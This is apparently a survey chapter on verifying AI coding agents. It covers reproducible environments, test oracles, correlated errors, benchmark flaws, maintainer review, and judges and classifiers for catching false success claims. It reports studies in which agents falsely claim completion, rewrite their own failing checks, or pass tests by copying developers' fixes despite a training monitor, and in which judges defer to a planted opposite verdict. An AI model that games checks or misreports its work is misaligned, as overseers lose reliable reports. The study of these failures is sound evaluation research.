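As the comparison of RepoLaunch and SWE-Builder showed, a working container doesn't guarantee a working script. One cause is a command that changes files and then fails during the agent's session. Hu and colleagues point out that copying such a command into the Dockerfile makes the build fail, but leaving it out loses its changes. Repo2Run avoids the problem by saving a snapshot of the container before each command that might alter it and restoring the snapshot if the command fails.

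An ordinary program then translates the successful commands into a Dockerfile. It must handle details such as environment variables, which last for a whole shell session but don't carry over from one `RUN` line of a Dockerfile to the next unless a separate instruction sets them. When the researchers had the language model write the Dockerfile from the session's history instead, only 82 of the 420 Dockerfiles built. When they removed the snapshots, 407 still built.

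The best agent in Eliseeva and colleagues' experiment had no such protection. Every command in its scripts had returned zero during the original session, yet 118 of the 665 Java and Kotlin scripts failed when the benchmark ran them in a new container. Lost state may explain some of these failures, and mismatched Java versions were another common cause of failed scripts in the experiment.

The obvious remedy is to run the finished script in a new environment before accepting it. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) describes a system that does this once the project's tests, or another chosen command, work in the original environment. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) describes a system that stores the setup commands together with the commands that verify them, so later agents can rerun both.

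Rerunning a script on the same day can't reveal that its result depends on the date. A line such as `pip install numpy` normally fetches the newest compatible version, so the same script can produce a different environment after each release. Repo2Run records the version of every package it installs. EnvPilot's benchmark ties each project to a single commit, a saved version of its code, because results change over time when a benchmark uses a project's latest code. But a commit fixes only the project's own files, so the environment can still change if those files list packages without specifying versions.

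Old projects can need extensive repair because of this drift. In DeployBench, 5 of the 10 projects released between 2011 and 2018 needed changes to work with current software, compared with 3 of the 41 newer ones. One of the old projects, a 2011 data storage system called SILT, relied on a feature that a library's developers later removed. GPT-5.3-Codex got SILT working by writing a 52-line substitute for the feature and changing eight other source files. GPT-5.4-Mini fixed the simpler incompatibilities but couldn't replace the missing feature, so it stopped and honestly reported partial success.

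Naming exact versions helps only while somebody still hosts them. Setup scripts usually download packages and source code, and sometimes large datasets, from servers that can go offline. Wang and colleagues had to leave out papers whose datasets or trained models were no longer available. Build instructions can also disappear when they are kept outside the repository, as they are for 39 of the 136 projects in Build-Bench that have them.

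Time limits make the result depend on the machine. Of Repo2Run's 59 failures, 32 were caused by running out of time while installing packages or running tests, and 21 by a lack of suitable hardware. Some of these setups might have passed on a faster machine, so the failures don't prove that the commands were wrong.

Flaky tests, which pass and fail at random on the same code, can cause a verifier to accept or reject wrongly. Suppose a verifier accepts any test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code. If it runs each version once, it has a 25% chance of accepting a test that passes half the time whether or not the bug is present. If it runs each version three times and requires the right result every time, the chance drops to 1.6%.

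Repetition also rejects some useful tests. A test that always fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code 95% of the time has a 14% chance of failing at least once in three runs on the fixed code.

A framework can avoid some of these problems by saving the finished container as an image, as SWE-Universe does. The image preserves the exact packages, so nobody has to download or install them again, although flaky tests and time limits remain. However, the image can keep working long after the script that built it no longer works, and the fault may go unnoticed until somebody needs to update a dependency and rebuild.

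## Why passing tests does not show that generated code is correct

Once a setup script works, a framework can test the code an agent writes. A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result for one input. The code may still fail on untested inputs, and the expected result may be wrong.

The corrected `page_count` function from the earlier example passes its tests for eight and ten items at four per page. But Python's `/` operator has limited precision, so the function returns one page too few for 9,007,199,254,740,993 items at one per page. Hardly anyone would call this a bug, because no website has that many items. An empty list is more realistic. The function returns zero pages for it, which is wrong if the site's owner wants a page that reads "no results", so somebody has to ask the owner before writing that test.

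### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever supplies the right answer to compare with a program's output. When a test expects `page_count(10, 4)` to equal 3, the oracle is whoever worked out that ten items, at four per page, need three pages. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. A computer can generate millions of inputs, but without an automated oracle a person has to judge every output.

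Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, questioned the assumption that testers have an oracle, meaning a way to tell whether a program's output is right. Weyuker calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists or if checking the output would take an extraordinary amount of time. Many scientific programs are non-testable in this sense, because people write them to find answers that nobody knows yet.

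Testers can sometimes check code without knowing the correct output. One technique that Barr and colleagues cover, metamorphic testing, checks a relation between the outputs of several runs. For example, doubling both the number of items and the number per page should leave the page count unchanged, and a program can check this on any input. But the original faulty function, which rounds down, also passes, since it gives two pages for ten items at four per page and two for twenty at eight.

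*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by the software-testing teacher Cem Kaner, therefore treats an oracle as a useful but fallible aid. A tester who relies on one can miss an error or raise a false alarm. These are the false acceptances and false rejections described in earlier sections, and tests can produce them as easily as model judges can.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

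Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how far a program can replace the oracle by reading code and deciding whether it is correct. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on which output, if any, the program gives for each input. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Returns the right page count for every input" is semantic and non-trivial. "Contains the text `math.ceil`" isn't semantic, and a one-line search can decide whether a program has that property.

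The page-count example is enough to show why the theorem holds. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a function returns the right count for every input. Take any other program P and put it inside the function:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    run(P)
    return -(-items // per_page)
```

Here `run(P)` runs P and ignores its output. If P eventually stops, the function then returns the right count for every input. If P runs forever, the function never returns, so it is wrong. The checker's result would therefore show whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

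The theorem rules out one procedure that decides every program. A checker can still give correct verdicts on many programs and no verdict on the rest. One failing test can still prove a program wrong, provided the expected result is right. People and computers can also prove particular programs correct. For `page_count`, with at least one item per page, a specification could have two conditions:

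- result × per_page ≥ items
- (result − 1) × per_page < items

Together, the two conditions require just enough pages to hold all the items. A few lines of algebra show that exact rounding up meets both conditions for every input. The `math.ceil` version does not, because it fails on the huge number above. But the conditions also require zero pages for an empty list. If the site's owner wanted a "no results" page, the function would be provably correct and still wrong for the site. A proof covers the inputs that tests didn't try, but someone still has to decide whether the specification is right.

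In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications and machine-checked proofs for all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. They also gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, whose patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. A model acting as auditor then looked for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. It found such inputs for nearly a third of the passing patches, so only 58.2% of all tasks had a patch that passed both the tests and the audit.

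That comparison uses the developers' fix as the standard for correct behavior. A patch can behave differently from the fix on an input not mentioned in the issue, and some of those differences may be harmless. The 58.2% is therefore better read as the share of patches with no detected difference in behavior from the fix than as the share that are correct.

When Opus 4.8 received the correct formal specification and a program that checks proofs, it passed the hidden tests on 94.0% to 96.2% of tasks, depending on the proof system. Some of the improvement over working without a specification came from learning which functions to change. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. The auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications it wrote, and usually rejected the others for covering only part of the behaviour the issue required.

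Even the benchmark's own proofs depend on assumptions about how the unchanged functions behave, and they apply to a translation of the fix into the proof system's language rather than to the Python that runs. Ma and colleagues test the assumptions and the translation heavily, but they state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches informal intent.

### When the code and its test share a mistake

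Agents usually write tests for their own code, so one misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose the website's owner writes: "Page numbers in our addresses start at 0. Add a function that returns the number of the last page." Ten items at four per page fill pages 0, 1 and 2, so the right answer is 2. The agent overlooks the first sentence and writes this:

```python
def last_page(items, per_page):
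    return -(-items // per_page)

def test_last_page():
    assert last_page(10, 4) == 3
    assert last_page(8, 4) == 2
```

Both assertions pass, and the test runs every line of the function. But both expected values are one too high, so the site's "last page" link leads to a page that doesn't exist. If another developer later submits a correct version, it will fail the test. Adding more assertions based on the same misreading wouldn't expose the error.

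This is a correlated error, meaning the check tends to be wrong in the same cases as the work. It raises *f*, the chance that a judge accepts wrong work. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 functions wrong, 20 through slips such as using the wrong variable and 10 through misreading the request. Its tests catch 80% of the slips and none of the misreadings. They accept 14 of the 30 wrong functions, 4 with slips and 10 with misreadings, so *f* is 47%. If the tests caught 80% of every kind of error, *f* would be 20%. Even if they caught every slip, *f* would still be 33% as long as they missed the misreadings.

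*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how far agents base their checks on the code they are given. Each of its 291 tasks gives the agent one written requirement, the project it belongs to and an implementation. The agent must write checks for that requirement and inputs to run them on. The researchers then run the checks on the known-correct implementation, on one that violates the requirement, and on others that still satisfy it and so should pass.

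| Agent | Missed the violation | Rejected acceptable code | Got everything right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6-sol | 18% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 35% | 21% | 50% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33% | 27% | 45% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 26% | 15% | 63% |

The violations are harder to find than ordinary bugs because Zhong and colleagues kept only those that the project's existing tests missed. Some rejections in the middle column may not be false alarms. Each acceptable alternative violates a different requirement of the same feature, so a check that rejects one may have detected a real bug outside its assignment. In a subset of 100 tasks, the agents also rejected the known-correct implementation in 0% to 15% of tasks, and these are clearer false alarms.

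Better inputs would have fixed only part of the problem. When the researchers supplied inputs known to expose the violation, GPT-5.6-sol's misses fell by about two-thirds and GLM-5.3's by half. About three-quarters of the other two agents' misses remained, because their checks accepted the wrong behaviour even when the inputs triggered it.

Zhong and colleagues tested correlated error most directly by repeating the 100 tasks but showing the agents the faulty implementation. The agents had instructions to follow the written requirement but didn't know whether the code met it. The share of tasks they got entirely right fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Rejections of the correct implementation, which the agents hadn't seen this time, rose to between 12% and 41%.

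When a check they had written failed on the code they were testing, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually concluded that the check was wrong and changed it. As a result, Opus 5 caught the violation in 33% of tasks instead of 66%. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually concluded that the code was wrong and caught almost as many violations as before. But their checks also included requirements that weren't in the specification, so they rejected the correct implementation more often.

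### Mistakes that later work builds on

An undetected error may do little harm if a person looks at the code the next day, but it can do more if an agent immediately adds to the code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures this with BOBA-Bench, which contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests grade every step, but the agent never sees the results.

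Ten models completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains, where the final code had to pass all the chain's hidden tests. A large drop is expected even from a low failure rate. If each of 20 independent requests had a 5% chance of failure, only 36% of chains would have no failures. The models did slightly better, finishing about 40% of chains without failing a request or breaking an earlier test. In some other chains, they fixed the failures before the end.

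The stronger evidence that errors spread comes from giving agents the same request on different versions of the code. On requests that came right after an undetected failure, agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' code than from their own broken code. Agents did about one percentage point worse on their own verified code than on the developers' code, so who wrote the code made little difference as long as it worked.

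Asking a model to review the work helped very little. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 implementations, half correct and half wrong, and on average their verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

On an evenly split set, 53% accuracy means that reviewers accept right work only 6 percentage points more often than wrong work (*t* − *f* = 0.06). For example, a reviewer might accept 86% of right work and 80% of wrong work. If 95% of submissions were right before review, this reviewer's approval would raise the chance that a submission is right to 95.3%. The test was hard, though, because an agent had already submitted the wrong implementations as finished, usually after its own tests had passed, so they contained few obvious failures. Reviewers may do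 better on less carefully filtered work or with more information.

A reliable outside signal helped more. After every failed request, Cuadron and Gupta sent the message "verification failed" and allowed one repair attempt. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The repairs also broke working features, so the share of chains in which an earlier test broke rose by 3 to 9 points.

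The message didn't tell the agent what was wrong. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating it for eight rounds raised the share of repaired failures from 30% to between 54% and 59%. Telling the agent once which tests had failed worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. When the researchers wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most two points, because agents almost never broke the working code.

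### Faults in the graders

All these experiments depend on hidden tests or reference implementations, which can also be wrong. While building and auditing their benchmark of revived and rebuilt software, Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their own verifiers. Of these, 24 caused the verifiers to reject correct work and two caused them to accept wrong work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

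Liu and colleagues first checked their verifiers by running a reference implementation through them, but this can't catch a mistake that the reference and the grading formula share. When they then solved each case exactly as the instructions said, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods couldn't meet.

In another case, three models produced the same foreign-currency figures, which differed from the reference answer. The reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined. Agreement between models was a useful warning here, but it doesn't prove the models are right. In a geometry task, four programs computed the same area, but the reference gave a different area and was correct. The program that generated the answers repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring it, while the grading program didn't.

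One of the two false acceptances was the fluid-dynamics program without a solver, described earlier. The other came from a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of the cases, which let a program get one of the 13 circuit designs provably wrong without losing marks.

The ratio of 24 to 2 probably exaggerates how much more common false rejections are. Researchers have a reason to look for a fault when a run fails, but less reason when a wrongly accepted program looks like a success. For example, Liu and colleagues cited the fluid-dynamics results as evidence of real solvers in an earlier version of their paper, before they found that the task didn't require one.

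OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports similar faults in a benchmark that experts had already screened. Three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI had kept 500. It later audited 138 of the 500, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each audited problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them.

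The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function, `get_annotation`, whose name appears nowhere in the description, the same fault as in the `to_bool` test described earlier. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, a problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

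A model can pass such tests by reproducing the original fix from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which was not explicitly specified in the description. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the web framework Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if 30% are broken, the model with that rate must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes could have come from weak tests, which human reviewers found in 9.4% of all tasks. In other cases, the model could have guessed what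 the tests required or remembered the fix.

### Working code that maintainers wouldn't merge

A change can work correctly and still be unusable in a particular project. The maintainers who look after an open-source project also want readable code, documentation and tests for new features. *Research Update*, an early and very small study by the evaluation organisation METR in August 2025, examined this difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

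Only one of those four had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four submissions ready, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do the tasks from scratch. For most of these submissions, the core function worked, as the passing tests indicated, but the tests didn't measure the remaining work.

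In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every model's merge rate by 0.68.

Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without it, merge rates were only a third to a half of test pass rates. The reasons for rejection included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the reported problem. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as human contributors normally do. The patches date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might produce better ones.

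METR's maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found valid work in only one. This finding and OpenAI's can both be true, because OpenAI's audit examined whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR examined whether a particular rejected patch was good. A weak model may submit a bad patch for a problem whose tests are also unfair.

### The Verification Horizon argument

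*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen language models, argues that no test or judge can solve this problem permanently. It starts from the premise that people don't fully specify what they want. Someone who requests a feature often can't list everything they expect until they see a result that lacks it. The website's owner, for example, may not think about empty lists until a visitor finds a blank screen.

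Their next premise is that every verifier is a proxy. A test suite, a scoring guide or a model trained to predict human ratings can only compare the work with a stand-in for what the person wanted. This follows closely from the first premise and is hard to dispute for ordinary software requests. It is weaker when the request is already formal, because if someone asks for a proof of a stated theorem, a proof checker tests almost exactly what they asked for.

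The last premise is that optimisation widens the difference between proxy and intent. Developers who train a model by rewarding passed tests reward every way of passing, including ways they didn't foresee, and better models find more of these unforeseen ways. The paper concludes that no fixed verifier can remain effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers.

The evidence for this premise comes from training a Qwen model with and without a monitor. The monitor read the record of each attempt and penalised suspicious steps, such as looking up the developers' fix online. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, with the last column calculated from the other two:

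| Training | Passed without a flagged step | Passed with a flagged step | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
| With the monitor | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |

The model trained without the monitor scored 12 points higher on the tests, but more than half of its passes involved a flagged step. This is good evidence that training can make a test score a worse measure of ability. It is weaker evidence about whether the code works, because a copied official fix is probably correct. The low rate of flagged steps also depends on the monitor recognising them, so the Qwen Team regularly searched for new tricks and added them to its list.

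This premise applies only where something selects for passing. Training does this, as does a framework that retries until its judge accepts the result. Running a new test once on finished code does not, although the agent may still have learned habits from similar tests during training.

The paper also cites Rice's theorem as independent support. The theorem shows that no perfect general checker exists, but it would hold even if people stated their intent with complete precision. It is therefore irrelevant to the premise about intent, and it doesn't imply that checking gets harder as models improve.

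*The Verification Horizon* assesses verifiers by three criteria. Scalability is whether a verifier can handle the amount of work that training requires. Faithfulness is how much of the real intent it captures. Robustness is whether its verdicts stay reliable on varied inputs and against a model that is learning to exploit it. According to the Qwen Team, tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of the intent, model judges are scalable and faithful but easy to exploit, and expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive to scale.

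This division overstates how reliable model judges and experts are. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench judged correctness poorly, although nobody had trained the code's authors to fool them. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had previously accepted.

It is hard to measure how faithfully tests reflect a task's instruction. To check its own tests, the Qwen Team built a quality judge, an agent that explores a task's environment and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The version that was best at judging the match saw examples and the developers' fix, and took a majority of three votes. Compared with human labels, it had 76% precision and 87% recall on this question, so about a quarter of its positive verdicts were wrong and it missed 13% of the cases it should have identified. Precision was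 higher on whether the instruction was clear, at 100%, with a recall of 83%.

### Has checking become harder than producing?

The Qwen Team claims that verifying a solution has become harder for coding agents than producing one. BOBA-Bench is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because its two figures, 95% of single requests completed and 53% of reviews correct, aren't comparable. Half of the reviewed implementations were wrong by design, so guessing would have scored 50%. On ordinary submissions, a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 95% of the time.

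SpecGuardBench gives somewhat better support. Even with a working implementation and a single written requirement, the agents wrote fully correct checks for at most 63% of tasks. But the researchers chose violations that existing tests had missed, and they didn't ask the agents to implement the same requirements, so there is no matching figure for how often the agents could write correct code.

Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty is deciding what to check. Given a correct formal specification, Opus 4.8 produced code that passed both the hidden tests and the proof checker on about 94% of tasks, and checking the code against the specification was mechanical. When the model had to write the specification, nearly half of its attempts failed the audit.

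Checking may also have become easier, even if not as quickly as producing code has. OpenAI writes that flaws in benchmarks are easier to detect than they were a short time ago, because models can now inspect prompts, tests and failed attempts in much greater depth. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each of those and marked more tasks as broken than the agents' review had.

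## What a second judge adds

A framework can put a second judge between the agent and the user. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the first judge accepted 27 right results and 21 wrong ones. Suppose a second judge also accepts 90% of right work and 30% of wrong work, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's. It then accepts about 24 of the right results and 6 of the wrong ones, which raises claim precision from 56% to 79%. But if many of the same convincing failures get past both judges, and the second accepts 80% of the 21 wrong results, precision reaches only 59%, and the second judge still rejects about three right results.

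So a second judge is worth little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Designers can make it more independent in three ways:

- **Separate context:** the judge doesn't read the agent's reasoning or its account of the work.
- **Different model:** the judge runs on a model that may have other blind spots.
- **Evidence the agent didn't produce:** the judge or the framework runs a test or opens the files itself.

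A judge can have one of these without the others. If a different model reads the whole conversation of the agent that ran `infer --help`, its only evidence is still a help page and the agent's claims. A copy of the agent's model that looks inside the output folder has better evidence, even though it shares the agent's blind spots.

### Claims and checked results on AnalysisBench

Bouzenia and colleagues compared four frameworks on AnalysisBench, a benchmark of 35 tasks like the Infer example. Each task pairs one of seven analysis tools with one of ten open-source projects written in C, C++ or Java. The researchers first did every task by hand and kept the output as a reference.

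RAG-Agent searches the web for instructions and then writes complete scripts. Mini-SWE-agent is the small general-purpose framework described earlier. ExecutionAgent specialises in getting a project to run in a container. In these three, the model decides when it has finished, while AnalysisAgent has a judge. Each framework attempted every task three times with each of four models.

The researchers verified results from only one of the three runs. For each result, a researcher reran the agent's setup and looked for the expected files, references to the project's own code, and signs of real analysis, such as warnings or generated tests. In each cell below, the first figure is the average share of tasks the agent claimed to have completed over three runs, and the second is the share verified in the one checked run.

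| Framework | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 73% / 9% | 98% / 6% | 49% / 3% | 93% / 23% |
| Mini-SWE-agent | 100% / 9% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 57% | 87% / 63% |
| ExecutionAgent | 30% / 40% | 63% / 54% | 50% / 57% | 86% / 77% |
| AnalysisAgent | 77% / 54% | 97% / 75% | 94% / 91% | 97% / 94% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, mini-SWE-agent claimed to have completed all 35 tasks in every run, and 20 of the results worked. With GPT-5-nano, it also claimed to have completed all 35, and three worked. Its claims therefore could not be used to tell working results from failed ones with either model.

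AnalysisAgent's gap is only three points with the two stronger models, but 22 or 23 points with the GPT-5 models. Its judge runs on the same model as the agent, so a weak agent also gets a weak judge. With GPT-5-mini, AnalysisAgent failed about a quarter of the tasks and seems to have submitted nearly all of those as finished.

Bouzenia and colleagues conclude that claimed success consistently overstates verified success, but ExecutionAgent is an exception with two models. With GPT-5-nano, its claimed success varied so much between runs that the checked run may have been a good one. That can't explain the result with DeepSeek-V3.2, because three runs that average 50% with a standard deviation of three points can't include one at 57%.

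Unless the table contains an error, ExecutionAgent must have produced some working results without claiming success. DeepSeek-V3.2 often returned empty replies in this framework, which may have ended some runs after the analysis had worked but before the agent could report it.

### From claim to verdict in AnalysisAgent

One of AnalysisAgent's successful runs applied KLEE, a tool that explores the paths through a program and generates test inputs, to the network scanner masscan. It took 29 cycles, 12 minutes and 39 cents. The framework takes such a run through these steps:

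1. The agent works through four stages: write the Dockerfile, install the analysis tool, build the project, and run the analysis. It can't use the terminal in the first stage, because no container exists yet.
2. An ordinary program shortens the output of each command. It keeps the first and last 1,000 characters and any line that matches one of 70 failure patterns, such as a compiler error.
3. When the agent claims to be done, the framework assembles the evidence package described earlier.
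4. The judge checks that KLEE ran on masscan and that the kind of output KLEE produces exists. It then compares the output with a sample that a model wrote from KLEE's documentation. The framework reuses this sample for every KLEE task.
5. If the judge rejects the claim, the agent receives the reason and continues until it runs out of cycles, time or money.

In the masscan run, the output listed 28 completed and 172 partial paths, and the judge accepted it.

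This judge uses the same model as the agent but has a separate context. Its evidence is only partly independent of the agent. The framework records the actual commands and their output, which the agent can't rewrite, but the agent chose the commands, and a language model writes the summaries of earlier stages. The judge runs nothing itself, so it might accept a convincing report that the agent had written by hand.

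### What removing the judge changed

Bouzenia and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of AnalysisAgent and ran each version once on the 35 tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows their percentages as numbers of tasks.

| Version | Claimed | Verified | False claims | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AnalysisAgent | 34 | 31 | 3 | $0.34 |
| Judge runs on Gemini-3-Flash | 31 | 28 | 3 | $0.36 |
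| No judge | 27 | 24 | 3 | $0.31 |
| No separate stages | 26 | 21 | 5 | $0.45 |
| Full logs instead of shortened ones | 23 | 18 | 5 | $0.37 |

With the judge, AnalysisAgent claimed to have completed 97% of tasks, and 89% of all tasks were verified as complete. Without it, the figures were 77% and 69%. The version with a judge got more tasks right, but the gap between claimed and verified was three tasks both times, so the judge didn't reduce the number of false claims that reached the user.

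At most three of the seven extra successes can have come from the judge sending unfinished work back for the agent to complete. The judge runs only after the agent claims to be done. Without a judge, the agent claimed to have finished 27 tasks and was wrong about three, so a judge could have sent back only those three. In the other eight runs, the agent never claimed to be done.

The remaining four successes must come from chance or from some other difference between the two versions. Chance seems less likely because the full version's claims varied by only about one task between runs in the main experiment. However, the version without a judge ran only once, so its results may vary more.

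Switching the judge to Gemini-3-Flash resulted in three fewer successes. That difference is too small to show that a judge on another model is worse, but it also gives no evidence that a different model helps. Shortening the logs and separating the stages made more difference than the judge did. Both change what the agent reads while it works, before anyone decides whether it has finished.

### Judges that read the transcript

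In the customer-service runs that Advani analysed, 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks ended in a false claim of success, compared with 3% on telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the outcome independently. This may have discouraged false claims, but telecom is the only domain with this arrangement, and it differs from the others in other ways.

Advani reports that agents falsely claimed completion in 75.8% of failures on AppWorld's app-based tasks. That figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes admit failure, and only runs where the agent recorded a status. Another 1,042 runs of the same designs stopped without recording one. If all of those runs also failed, the rate would drop to about 49%. The agents also ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

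Advani then asked five models to judge 295 of the customer-service runs. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence, which together form a suspicion score. The study evaluates these scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

No judge scored above 0.64 under any of the five prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message, compared with 0.58 when the message was included. Removing the message also raised the scores of three of the other four judges, with gains ranging from less than 0.01 to about 0.08. These results modestly support judging in a separate context.

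The judges seem to have relied on how confident the agent sounded. All the runs in this comparison had failed, but on a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs in which the agent admitted failure.

Advani gave three judges the official task specification, including the list of expected actions, but this helped less than one might expect. Sonnet scored 0.63, and the other two stayed at 0.53. The judges also had the tool results, so in principle they could have compared the expected actions with what the agent had done. But the transcript still included the agent's closing message, and Advani did not test the specification with the agent's words removed from the transcript.

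The judges' best AppWorld score, 0.54, is much weaker evidence of their ability. All 200 runs in that test were failures, and the agent falsely claimed success in half of them and reported honestly in the other half. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" all 200 times, which would not have separated the false claims from the honest reports. The judges also saw only the agent's calls to the apps, without the apps' replies.

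### Can a simple classifier replace the judge?

Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words, giving less weight to common ones. One reached an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service runs whose tasks were not in the training data. Phrases such as "has been", "successfully" and "refund of" were among its most useful clues. On AppWorld, a classifier that counted calls and pairs of consecutive calls scored 0.95, but it had learned to tell false claims from honest failures, which was a different task from the judges'.

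Some of the 0.83 may come from how Advani labeled the data. Advani identified false successes by searching failed runs for phrases such as "has been" and "successfully", so a classifier gets some credit for finding those phrases again. Hiding the 30 most useful words and phrases barely changed the score, but the same tasks appeared in training and testing for that experiment, so the classifier could have learned which tasks tend to fail.

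The paper's practical comparison also overstates the classifier's advantage. Advani reports that if a team reviews the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best model judge finds 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 21% of them by flagging 10% of its runs. The classifier is still well ahead on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of false successes.

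Whether such a classifier would work on a new agent depends on what is new about it:

- **A new model on familiar kinds of task:** average AUROC was 0.91 on customer service and 0.86 on AppWorld when Advani left one model family out of training.
- **A new domain:** a classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version recovered to 0.83, while a more flexible version got worse.
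- **A newer generation of agents:** a classifier trained on runs from 2024 scored 0.73 on the newer benchmark.

A new agent may also write differently. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite 50 honest admissions of failure as confident reports of success, which turned each run into a false success. The classifier flagged only ten. The 40 it missed are a bigger concern than the ten changed verdicts, which Advani presents as the weakness. A team could use such a classifier to choose which runs to inspect, provided it keeps checking the classifier on fresh examples, but the classifier can't establish that any particular refund was paid.

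### Judges that can inspect the work

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested how well a judge holds on to a correct verdict when it can open the files and run commands itself. They gave four models the full record of each run and tools to inspect the result, on five sets of tasks that included databases, file systems and SWE-bench Verified.

Each model first judged every run three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The models then reversed up to 40% of their initially correct verdicts, depending on the model and the tasks.

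In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database, found all 200 and passed the run. With the note in place, it made similar queries and found the same 200 records. It reported that the migration appeared complete, but failed the run because the expert had said it failed.

A panel of three models compared the verdicts before and after the note and attributed 67% of the harmful changes by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 75% of those by the Opus model, to this kind of deference. The two smaller judges more often stopped looking too soon or invented a reason to agree. The Claude judges changed their verdicts slightly more often in runs where they had investigated longer. That might only mean that harder cases take longer, but it suggests that telling a judge to look harder won't solve the problem.

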